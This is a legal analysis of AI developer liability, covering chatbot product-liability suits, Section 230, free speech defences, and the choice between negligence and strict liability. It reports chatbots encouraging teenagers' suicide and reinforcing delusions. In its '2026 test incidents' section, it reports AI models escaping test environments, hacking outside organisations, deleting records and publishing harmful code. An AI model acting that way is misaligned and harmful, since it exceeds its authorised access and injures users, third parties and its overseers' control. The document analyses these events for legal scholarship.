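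Many of these rulings decide less than they seem to. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), Judge McLaughlin tentatively allowed a claim that the Uber app is a product to proceed, because a judge must accept the claimant's allegations at that stage. The judge also noted that a California trial court's written decisions set no precedent. *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025) carries more weight because it comes from an appeals court. The Missouri Court of Appeals revived a product liability claim over the Lyft app, brought after passengers killed a driver.

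### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot concerns Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. After her 14-year-old son died by suicide, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that he had become addicted to the app. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, product liability and unfair business practices. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in central Florida, let the case proceed except for the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

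Character Technologies had argued that its app was a service. Conway held that it was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* summarises the holding in the same words. Garcia could therefore bring product claims over the app's failure to confirm users' ages and to give them enough control over indecent content, but not over the content of the conversations. The judges in *Winter* drew the same line between a book and its ideas. Chambers compares Conway's ruling to the federal decision on social media.

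Google did not run the app, but Garcia alleged that it had helped integrate its models and had supplied the computing infrastructure. Conway allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component maker. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* treats the ruling as a sign that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. For a developer that sells model access to other firms, the decision on Google may be the most important part of the ruling, because it suggests that a supplier may be liable even when the app carries another company's name.

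Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she assumed Garcia's allegations were true. She did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death. In July 2025 she refused to allow an early appeal, and in January 2026 the parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) write that the court agreed with Garcia that Character.AI was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open when the case settled. Both readings are defensible, since Conway answered the question for design claims on facts that nobody had yet proved. Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet cases, suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories of this kind may give claimants false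 hope, although he also raises the possibility that such lawsuits will overwhelm the AI industry. Conway's reasoning does not bind other courts, but they may adopt it if they find it persuasive.

### How a jury would judge a chatbot that encourages self-harm

Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot over several weeks that he wants to die. The chatbot sympathises, tells him that his family would not understand, and never directs him to anyone who could help. He kills himself, and his parents sue over the chatbot, claiming that its design was defective.

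The parents of Adam Raine plead the consumer expectations test against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal. The jurors would decide, in order, how an ordinary person uses the chatbot, what safety that person expects, whether the chatbot fell short, and whether the shortfall caused Raine's death. The test is attractive to claimants because they do not have to design a better chatbot. Few parents expect a homework tool to encourage suicide, but the expectation is less clear for an app that offers dark role-play to adults. A developer could also argue, as the social media companies did, that no two users have the same experience.

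The risk-utility test is more demanding. The parents would have to identify a feature of the design, propose an alternative, and show that it would have reduced the danger at acceptable cost. The alternative must be a design that engineers could have built, not just an aim such as "a chatbot that never encourages suicide." It could be a program that scans each conversation for signs of suicidal intent, stops the role-play and connects the user to a crisis line. It could also be age checks, alerts to parents, or training that makes the chatbot less likely to agree with whatever the user says.

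To prove that such a design was practical, the parents could point to a rival that already used it, the developer's own experiments, or perhaps a later version of the chatbot. Federal courts generally don't admit improvements made after an injury as evidence of a defect, but California courts do in strict liability cases.

Software also allows a kind of proof that was impossible with Gladys Escola's bottle, because an expert can feed the teenager's messages into the same model with the safeguard switched on and see how it responds. Since a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, the expert would have to repeat the test many times and report how often the safeguard worked. But once the safer version gives a different reply, the rest of the recorded conversation is no longer a reliable guide, because the teenager might have written something different too.

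The cost of a safeguard includes lost usefulness as well as engineering. A sensitive safeguard will interrupt novelists, nurses and people who find it helpful to talk about suicidal thoughts. In the running example, suppose ten of the 100 ordinary injuries each year follow conversations like this one. Suppose also that a safeguard would prevent six of those ten and cost $4 million a year, including the cost of needless interruptions. It would avoid $6 million of harm, which is more than it costs, so the design without it is defective.

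Each victim must still show that the safeguard would probably have saved him. If nothing distinguishes one victim from another, each had a 60% chance of being saved by it, so all ten families collect, for $10 million in total. If the only available safeguard instead costs $3 million and prevents four injuries, it is still worth having, but each family can show only a 40% chance. The developer then pays nothing and has no financial reason to install it. Replaying the conversations could solve this problem if it showed which four people the safeguard would have helped.

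Lawyers usually add a failure-to-warn claim. In its *Complaint* (2026), the law firm Edelson PC sues OpenAI on behalf of an anonymous woman on five grounds, including defective design, failure to warn and ordinary negligence. A warning costs almost nothing, so the developer can hardly argue that giving one was impractical. It may be hard to prove that a warning would have helped, since a teenager in despair is unlikely to heed small print, but a warning to his parents might have done more.

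### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most liability for what their users post. It is less certain whether it also covers a platform's own design choices. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. The Supreme Court did not decide the Section 230 question. Sharkey notes that Google's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, told the justices she was worried about product liability claims, not defamation claims. Some courts have since refused to dismiss design claims against social media companies on Section 230 grounds.

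This defence is weaker for chatbot developers, because their own system writes the reply. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots. A developer might still be able to use it if its chatbot only repeated a web page that someone else wrote.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is probably the more serious defence for AI companies. Character Technologies compared Garcia's suit to earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Its lawyer said that "the medium makes no difference", according to Courthouse News. Judge Conway was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, though Payne (2025), in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, adds "at least for now".

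FIRE, a free speech organisation, supported the company's request for an appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that if AI output has no protection, the government will have almost limitless power over the information that AI systems provide, and private claimants could sue to force developers to remove views the claimants dislike. The concern has some merit, because a developer that fears a verdict over one conversation may block a whole subject for all users.

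Conway's distinction between design and expression avoids much of the problem, because an age check does not suppress any idea. But it may also exclude the claims most closely tied to the injury. Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, and the chatbot replied with an affectionate farewell. An age check would not have helped Shamblin, who was an adult. To fit within Conway's distinction, a claimant in such a case would have to object to the missing safeguard rather than the farewell, and OpenAI could respond that the safeguard's only purpose is to change what the chatbot says.

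### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him instructions. Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI* describes the case as apparently the first to ask a court to apply the law on harmful consumer products to a generative AI chatbot. When Mondaq reviewed the litigation in February 2026, the court had not ruled on duty, defect or causation.

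That month the San Francisco court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) mentions several other suits that claimants had filed by then. The order concerns how the courts will manage the cases and, despite its title, does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

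A related case is before a federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and both estates have sued. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the suit over Soelberg's suicide because of the state case over his mother's death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge refused in April. He doubted that the state case would settle every issue in the federal one.

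OpenAI has disputed the product label most directly in suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Claimants say that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan the attack. In September 2026, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). By October it was asking the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

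These cases will probably be harder to win than *Raine*, because the gunman's own crime was the direct cause of the victims' harm, and much of what he learned from the chatbot may be available in any library. The claimants would have a stronger case if they showed that the conversations made his intentions obvious and that a practical safeguard would have detected the danger.

Google makes a related argument in a California suit over another suicide. According to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), Google argues in a motion that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable subject for product liability. SCOCAblog's hammer comparison only partly answers this, because a chatbot, unlike a hammer, generates each reply itself. Still, the developer trains the model, and a jury can judge how often it produces dangerous replies.

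Claimants do not always describe ChatGPT as a product. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over a schedule ChatGPT had designed for reducing her medication. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that the chatbot was effectively practising medicine without a licence. That allegation may persuade a jury, but it makes ChatGPT sound like a professional service, which courts exempt from strict liability.

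State governments have also sued, first Florida in June 2026 and then eight more states on 14 October. In the October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state can prove that a company misled the public without proving that its chatbot is a product, so these suits could succeed even if the private product claims fail.

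In September, Florida also asked a judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models until the company adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Such an order would stop development instead of putting a price on its risk.

### Harm without a sale

Product liability applies only to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a product, so it does not cover some of the ways an advanced model could cause a disaster. If thieves steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and use them in an attack, the developer has not distributed them. The victims would have to sue for negligence and show that the developer guarded the weights carelessly.

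A model can also do damage before its release, such as when a company uses it for internal research or loses control of it during a test. The October suits against OpenAI raise this issue. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states cite the company's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Someone injured by an unreleased agent would struggle to argue that it was a defective product on the market.

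Whether product law covers openly released models is less clear. A company can fall under product law even if it charges nothing, since a business that hands out free samples is still distributing them commercially. The same reasoning could well apply to a company that publishes a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services, but probably not to a university or hobbyist with nothing to sell.

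Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and the developer would then argue that the product that caused the harm was not the one it released. Sharkey's answer draws on the turbine case, in which the manufacturer had reason to know that others would add asbestos. If a developer learns that people are retraining its image generator to produce abusive pictures of children, it may have a duty to warn or to build in safeguards. That duty would be hard to apply to weights already on thousands of computers, because the developer cannot recall them, so the claim would have to focus on the decision to release them.

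### The effect on the effective liability rate

In the running example, one ordinary victim in four recovers, and the developer pays $75 million a year for $600 million of expected harm. Suppose courts everywhere accepted the developer's model as a product, and half of ordinary victims recovered. Payments to them would double to $50 million. With the $50 million expected payment for the disaster, the total would be $100 million, and the effective liability rate would rise from 12.5% to about 17%. Even if every ordinary victim recovered in full, the rate would reach only 25%, the same as with a damages multiplier of 4.

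The gain from one in four to one in two could also disappear. The example assumes that disaster victims always win and collect up to the developer's $50 billion. If half the risk of disaster came from stolen weights or internal use, and no claim over those events succeeded, the expected payment for the disaster would fall to $25 million. The total would return to $75 million and the rate to 12.5%.

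Even for ordinary injuries, the increase in the liability rate is uncertain for now. Each state's courts can decide differently whether an AI system is a product, unless a legislature settles the question, as some bills would. A plaintiff who wins may still not be paid, as Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 shows. Product liability therefore raises the rate most for common physical injuries caused by a released system whose developer can afford to pay.

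## The view that negligence should remain the main rule

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that ordinary negligence should be the foundation of AI liability, with product liability as a possible supplement. One of his reasons is that people harmed by a stolen model, or by an agent that escapes from a test, cannot bring a product claim, because the developer has sold nothing. Most scholars who have written about AI liability want a stricter rule than negligence.

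### A duty that does not depend on a sale

Ramakrishnan gives examples of AI harm that the general duty of reasonable care covers but product liability does not. A developer sends its model to a government laboratory with poor security, and a foreign adversary intercepts it. Another developer lends a model to a testing firm without checking whether the firm employs a spy. A third uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards, where it encourages a man's delusions about his brother until the man attacks his brother.

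Courts have already applied negligence law to the theft of dangerous things. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

Negligence also covers what a developer's staff do after a release. Suppose an employee ignores an alert about a suspicious account, and the customer then uses the model in a cyberattack. The model may have no design flaw, so asking jurors about alternative designs would not address the employee's conduct. Under a negligence instruction, jurors would compare that conduct with what a reasonably careful person would have done.

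Bystanders may also do better under negligence, because product liability developed to protect consumers. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a product claim by people harmed by a fertiliser bomb, because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Claimants can often plead negligence and product liability together, which weakens Ramakrishnan's case for keeping AI out of product law. But he worries that jurors who hear both claims will let questions about the product influence how they judge the developer's conduct.

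### Benefits the developer does not capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, even though they collect only some of the benefit they create. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. The answers earn the developer $5 million a year and are worth another $40 million to users and their families, who don't pay for it. Even with sensible safeguards, a few people use the answers to harm themselves, causing $12 million in harm a year.

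| | Society | Developer at a liability rate of 1 | Developer under negligence, if the answers are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's earnings | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Unpaid benefit to others | $40 million | $0 | $0 |
| Harm | −$12 million | −$12 million | $0 |
| Total | $33 million | −$7 million | $5 million |

At a liability rate of 1, the developer would make the chatbot refuse these questions, and society would lose $33 million a year. Under negligence, the chatbot would keep answering them. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is especially serious for general-purpose models, because their developers make many such decisions about what a model will and won't do.

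One old reply, which an English judge made about dangerous machines in 1880, is that a business should close if it cannot pay for the damage it does. But the dosage answers are worth having even though they can't earn enough to cover the damage they cause. Ramakrishnan gives vaccines as a real example of a valuable product that liability has probably driven from the market.

Shavell and Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, would instead charge for the harm and subsidise the benefits. A general grant would not solve the problem, because if the government gave the developer $20 million a year to support AI, the developer could still save $7 million by refusing dosage questions. The subsidy would have to depend on the developer answering those questions, and officials would need to work out a similar payment for every other useful but risky feature.

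A negligence court also has to weigh benefits, but it can do so more roughly, because it only needs to decide whether the answers do more good than harm. Benefits of $45 million against harm of $12 million leave plenty of room for error. The drawback is that the injured people and their families bear the $12 million while everyone else enjoys the benefits.

Negligence can suppress useful features too, since juries make mistakes and even a successful defence is expensive. Ramakrishnan would have judges dismiss some claims early by ruling that the developer owed no duty, as they have done in claims against car dealers who didn't check whether buyers had driving licences. The strength of the whole argument depends on the size of the benefits that developers aren't paid for, which is hard to measure. The argument is weak for a feature whose customers pay roughly what it is worth to them.

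### Harm to money and feelings

Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds people. Ramakrishnan admits that current negligence law would probably give the victims nothing, because it seldom covers purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on an audit that accountants had carelessly prepared. Judge Cardozo, who had allowed injured drivers to sue Buick, refused to let the lender recover for negligence because it had no special relationship with the accountants.

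Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts repeating what sound like market tips. The trader owes nothing to people who lose money by acting on the tips. Existing doctrine treats the developer of the fraudulent agent the same way, and it gives no remedy to a child who suffers severe distress but no physical injury after sexualised conversations with a chatbot.

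Some scholars would fill this gap by treating the AI system like an employee and holding the developer liable for its wrongs. Ramakrishnan objects that liability would then depend on irrelevant technical details. If a chatbot makes up the claim that a poisonous mushroom is edible, a court might call the chatbot negligent. If it takes the claim from a faulty database that the developer supplied, the chatbot may have behaved reasonably, and under this rule the developer would escape liability even though it chose the database carelessly.

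He would instead draw new duties of care from intentional torts and criminal law. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release an agent that does things, such as fraud, that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. Victims would still have to prove that the developer was careless. He thinks a general duty to avoid causing distress would go too far. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, some users grieved as if they had lost a friend, and such a duty might have let them sue.

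For support, Ramakrishnan cites a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who it knew, or should have known, might commit fraud. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer may know only that models of a certain kind sometimes deceive people in tests. Ramakrishnan answers that the developer is more closely connected to the wrong than the bank was, because it made the agent. He also notes that many developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour. He considers the change modest, but many judges may hesitate, because courts were resisting claims for purely financial loss long before *Ultramares*.

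### Letting the behaviour prove the carelessness

Even where a duty clearly exists, proving that the developer breached it can be expensive, because the claimant may need the company's internal records and an expert to explain them. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent experts once worked for the leading AI companies and may still own shares in them, while testing organisations depend on those companies for access to models.

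He proposes that plainly wrong behaviour by a model should be enough for a jury to find its developer careless. If a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, the parents could get their case to a jury without any other evidence of breach. Gladys Escola made a similar argument about her exploding bottle. The developer could still offer evidence that it had been careful, and the jury could believe it. A stronger version would require the developer to prove its care.

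Courts would need to decide what counts as plainly wrong. Ramakrishnan suggests behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or that violates a clear expectation of safety. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis would not qualify, because even careful developers' systems sometimes get hard cases wrong.

This would make negligence resemble strict liability for the worst failures, which would reduce some of negligence's advantages. A claimant who doesn't have to prove carelessness has less reason to expose what happened inside the company. But Ramakrishnan expects claimants to keep investigating, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages. Adam Raine's parents, for example, allege that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market over the objections of safety staff.

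The proposal would raise the effective liability rate by making claims cheaper to bring. In the running example, if one in three ordinary victims recovered compensation instead of one in four, the developer's total expected payments would rise from $75 million to about $83 million, and the rate from 12.5% to about 14%.

### Proving that carelessness caused the harm

A claimant has to show that the developer's carelessness caused her injury, not just that its model did. Suppose a developer skips a week of safety tests and its chatbot later gives a user dangerous advice. The user has to show that the tests would probably have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the chatbot back. Weil argues that this may be difficult because nobody can trace how a model produced a particular answer.

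Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof required when the ordinary rule would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors at a naval hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her husband had to show that the overdose, rather than a normal dose, had caused it. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. By the same reasoning, a jury could conclude that skipping tests for dangerous advice caused an injury from such advice.

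Courts do something similar in warning cases. It is hard to prove that someone would have obeyed a warning she never saw, so many courts presume that she would have. This is called the heeding presumption.

Judges may go further when the carelessness is serious. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor disappeared from his ship, and the crew noticed more than five hours after anyone had last seen him. The captain did not turn back. The sailor might well have drowned already, but the appeals court held the shipowner liable for full damages.

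These cases show that opacity need not defeat every negligence claim. But the outcome depends heavily on the judge, because whether to relax the proof required is partly discretionary. A developer can't easily predict whether a court will follow *Zuchowicz* or insist on stronger evidence.

### Judging the people who build AI

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi defends negligence because it focuses on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. He thinks rules focused on the technology let engineers distance themselves from the harm it does. Under the usual standard of reasonable care, a hobbyist who trains a model must know what any prudent person doing that work would know. Nobody has to use cutting-edge research, but following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry is careless.

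Choi suggests that customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers, may suit AI better while methods are changing so quickly. A doctor who follows an accepted school of practice is not negligent, even if most doctors disagree with it. The same standard would protect AI developers who try different approaches to safety, and would require experts to explain in court what the industry normally does. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, and if none of them takes a worthwhile precaution, customary care would excuse them all.

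In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Maarten Herbosch, a law professor in Belgium, reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents, which act with little or no human supervision. He argues that tort law needs adjustments for complexity, opacity and uncaptured benefits, but not a new framework. He compares uncertainty about what caused an AI accident to the uncertainty in medical malpractice cases, where a badly treated patient might not have recovered even with proper care. He gives product liability a larger role than Ramakrishnan does, and would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Makers are liable for manufacturing defects however careful they were, so this would bring strict liability into many AI cases.

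### The 2026 test incidents

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, a model confused a real company with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. In another, a model published harmful code that 15 outside systems installed. If the affected organisations sued Anthropic for negligence, they would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

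Some of the claims could fail at the outset because the defendant owed no duty of care. The incidents injured nobody physically, and much of the loss was probably the cost of investigating the intrusions and securing the systems. Ramakrishnan discusses a hypothetical model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, and he concludes that tort law currently offers no remedy. He proposes that courts borrow a duty from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. The company that lost records would have a better claim under existing law if the court treated the deletion as property damage.

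Breach looks easier to prove. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) lists precautions that could have helped, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran. TechSpot quotes the company calling the incidents a "failure of operational security". The burden of these precautions seems small compared with the danger of accidentally releasing a hacking agent onto the internet.

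Anthropic could respond that an outside specialist built the test environments and that neither company knew about the open connection. A jury could still find both careless. Anthropic could also point out that the earliest incident happened in January 2026, months before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Courts judge care by what a reasonable developer knew at the time, so the same mistake would be harder to excuse now. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, the organisations' claims would reach the jury anyway, because breaking into their systems would have been a crime if a person had done it.

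The case for causation depends on which careless act the organisations allege. If they blame the open connection, they can quote Anthropic's own view that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Anthropic could not easily blame the model's independent decisions either, since Choi considers that a weak defence for a developer that let an unpredictable system operate without proper controls.

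Negligence in the training is harder to prove. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their task recklessly, but it could not find a single root cause. It later recreated one situation in a simulation, where Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful code, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. If better training would have cut the rate from 80% to 30%, it would have prevented 50 of every 80 harmful actions, or 62.5%, which is enough to show that it would probably have prevented a given incident. But the organisations would also have to prove that a reasonable developer could have trained the model that way at the time, and Anthropic cautions that simulated results may not apply to the real world.

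Damages would cover only what each organisation lost. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them, so their losses before then may have been small. Anthropic would owe nothing for a test that ran with an open connection but harmed nobody, however dangerous the test was.

A different incident shows how much a negligence claim depends on identifying the careless decision. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during its own testing, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Because the access was deliberate, a claimant could not point to an accidental connection. She would have to show that the institute was careless to allow the access, or that Anthropic was careless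 to supply the model without its usual safeguards.

### The jump at the standard of care

Negligence does not make a developer pay in proportion to the risk it creates. In the running example, if courts require the $60 million testing programme and every victim of a careless developer collects in full, the developer owes $600 million without the programme and nothing with it. The programme reduces expected harm by only a third, to $400 million, but it reduces the developer's liability rate from 1 to 0. A careful developer that causes $40 million of expected harm also pays nothing, although it creates only a tenth as much risk.

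The size of the jump depends on how courts handle causation. Testing would have prevented only a third of the harm. If courts could identify the victims it would have saved, a careless developer would pay $200 million, which is the harm its carelessness caused. But courts usually can't identify them. Under the ordinary standard of proof, nobody collects, because each victim can show only a one-in-three chance that testing would have saved her, and the developer loses nothing by skipping the programme. If the court relaxes the standard, every victim may collect, and damages return to $600 million.

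The jump in liability under negligence can be useful when most harm goes uncompensated. Suppose, as in the original example, that a careless developer pays only $75 million a year. At a flat rate of 12.5%, testing reduces its payments by $25 million, which is less than the $60 million cost of testing, so the developer does not test. Under negligence, testing eliminates the full $75 million, so the developer tests. Ramakrishnan makes a related argument about developers that could not pay for a catastrophe in full.

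Developers also don't know exactly how much care a jury will require, so each extra precaution lowers their chance of being found liable, and their expected payments fall gradually instead of all at once. The next table adds the $150 million monitoring programme, which would prevent another $100 million of harm. The assumed chance that a jury finds the developer careless is 90% if the developer does nothing, 50% if it tests, and 10% if it tests and monitors. As before, every victim collects in full if the developer is found careless.

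| Safety spending per year | Expected harm | Expected payment | Liability rate | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $600 million | $540 million | 90% | $540 million |
| Testing ($60 million) | $400 million | $200 million | 50% | $260 million |
| Testing and monitoring ($210 million) | $300 million | $30 million | 10% | $240 million |

Uncertainty smooths the jump and makes payments more proportional in one respect, because if the developer doubled its users and took the same care, its expected harm and expected payments would both double. But the liability rate still falls from 90% to 10% as the developer takes more care, so the developer can gain more from a precaution than society does. Here it buys the monitoring programme because doing so cuts its expected payments by $170 million, even though the programme costs $150 million and prevents only $100 million of harm.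 The rate would stay at 100% only if juries found the developer careless every time, which would amount to strict liability.

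## The view that frontier AI calls for strict liability

Weil wants the law to treat building and releasing the most capable models as an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would then be strictly liable for the harm those models cause, no matter how careful they were. He argues for this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming 2027) and *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (July 2026). His framework also includes insurance requirements and punitive damages, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

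Strict liability for frontier AI, like strict liability for explosives and wild animals, wouldn't require the victim to have bought anything, so it could cover harm caused by a stolen model or an agent that escapes from a test.

### Whether a frontier model meets the legal test

Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), in its volume on physical and emotional harm, sets two conditions for strict liability. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The Restatement (Second) has judges weigh six factors instead, so common usage counts against strict liability but doesn't rule it out.

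Blasting meets both conditions. Even a careful crew that measures the charge and clears the site can send a rock through a stranger's roof, and few people do this kind of work.

For AI, Weil considers the size of the remaining risk the key issue. Ordinary injuries probably don't justify strict liability. The model in the running example injures 100 people a year, and driving, which courts leave to negligence, injures far more. The case for strict liability would have to rest on the 1-in-1,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster. Judges who ruled on blasting had many examples of flying rock to go by, but no AI disaster on that scale has happened, so judges ruling on AI would have to rely on experts who disagree.

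The claimant must also show that reasonable care can't remove the danger. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, relies on AI creators' admission that they do not know what their technology can do. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that safeguards against AI hacking are bound to be imperfect. The paper's main example is the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face and other services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. But Porcaro also writes that OpenAI ran the test with few safeguards, which makes the incident a better example of carelessness than of a danger that care can't remove.

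In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railroad sought to hold a chemical shipper strictly liable after a tank car leaked thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused because careful maintenance and handling could have prevented the leak, and negligence law could deal with a failure to take that care.

Misuse raises another problem, because if criminals use a model to attack a power grid, not everyone involved is taking reasonable care. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items strictly liable under this doctrine, quoting the Restatement's comment that the danger of guns lies in their improper use, not their sale. Similarly, a blaster is strictly liable for damage from flying rock, but the maker of the dynamite normally isn't. A developer resembles the dynamite maker when it sells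 access to its model, and the blaster when it runs the model itself, in a test or for its own research. The doctrine therefore fits best in some of the cases that product liability can't reach.

Whether frontier AI is uncommon depends on how a court defines the activity. More than a billion people use AI, but only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and Weil argues that training and deploying one is clearly not in common usage. His argument has support in *Klein v. Pyrodyne* (1991), where Washington's Supreme Court held that public fireworks displays were abnormally dangerous because few people put them on, even though crowds watch them every Fourth of July.

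The Restatement (Third)'s comments are less helpful to Weil. They treat power lines and gas mains as being in common usage, even where one company runs them, because the lines and mains reach most people's homes. A chatbot on a billion phones looks a lot like a gas main, while an unreleased model under test is closer to a fireworks display.

Training may also become common. Ramakrishnan cites Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who predicted in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half.

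A claimant who overcame these obstacles would still need an injury that the doctrine covers. Porcaro concedes that it has traditionally covered bodily injury and property damage, so a company that lost only data might recover nothing.

Courts have also been slow to classify new activities as abnormally dangerous. Some states added fumigation with poisonous gas, rocket testing and toxic waste disposal during the twentieth century, but those rulings came decades apart, and courts rejected other activities, such as gun sales. Weil's proposal would therefore probably have a better chance in a legislature, which can declare an activity abnormally dangerous even if it does not meet section 20. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would do this for frontier models.

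### Whether negligence can reach the decision to build

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to judge AI developers' conduct as narrowly as they judge drivers'. If an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. In an AI case, courts would ask whether the developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all, given what the system can do and how little anyone knows about controlling it.

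The difference matters most when a developer takes every precaution experts know of and its model still causes terrible harm. Weil argues in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, as quoted by Ramakrishnan, that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In those cases, no court could name a precaution the developer should have taken, so the victims would bear the loss.

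Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a system nobody can make safe can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case brought by the estate of a woman who took Wyeth's diet drug Redux and later died of a lung disease. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company's duty of care can require it to keep a drug off the market, not just warn about it. A company breaches that duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

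*Lance* disproves the claim that the decision to sell a product can never be negligent. But the product must be too harmful for anyone to use, which is hardly true of a chatbot that helps millions of people. The English case that Ramakrishnan quotes, *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), has a similar weakness. Lord Reid said that nobody should play cricket on a ground where playing creates a substantial risk, but the woman hit by the ball lost because the risk was so small.

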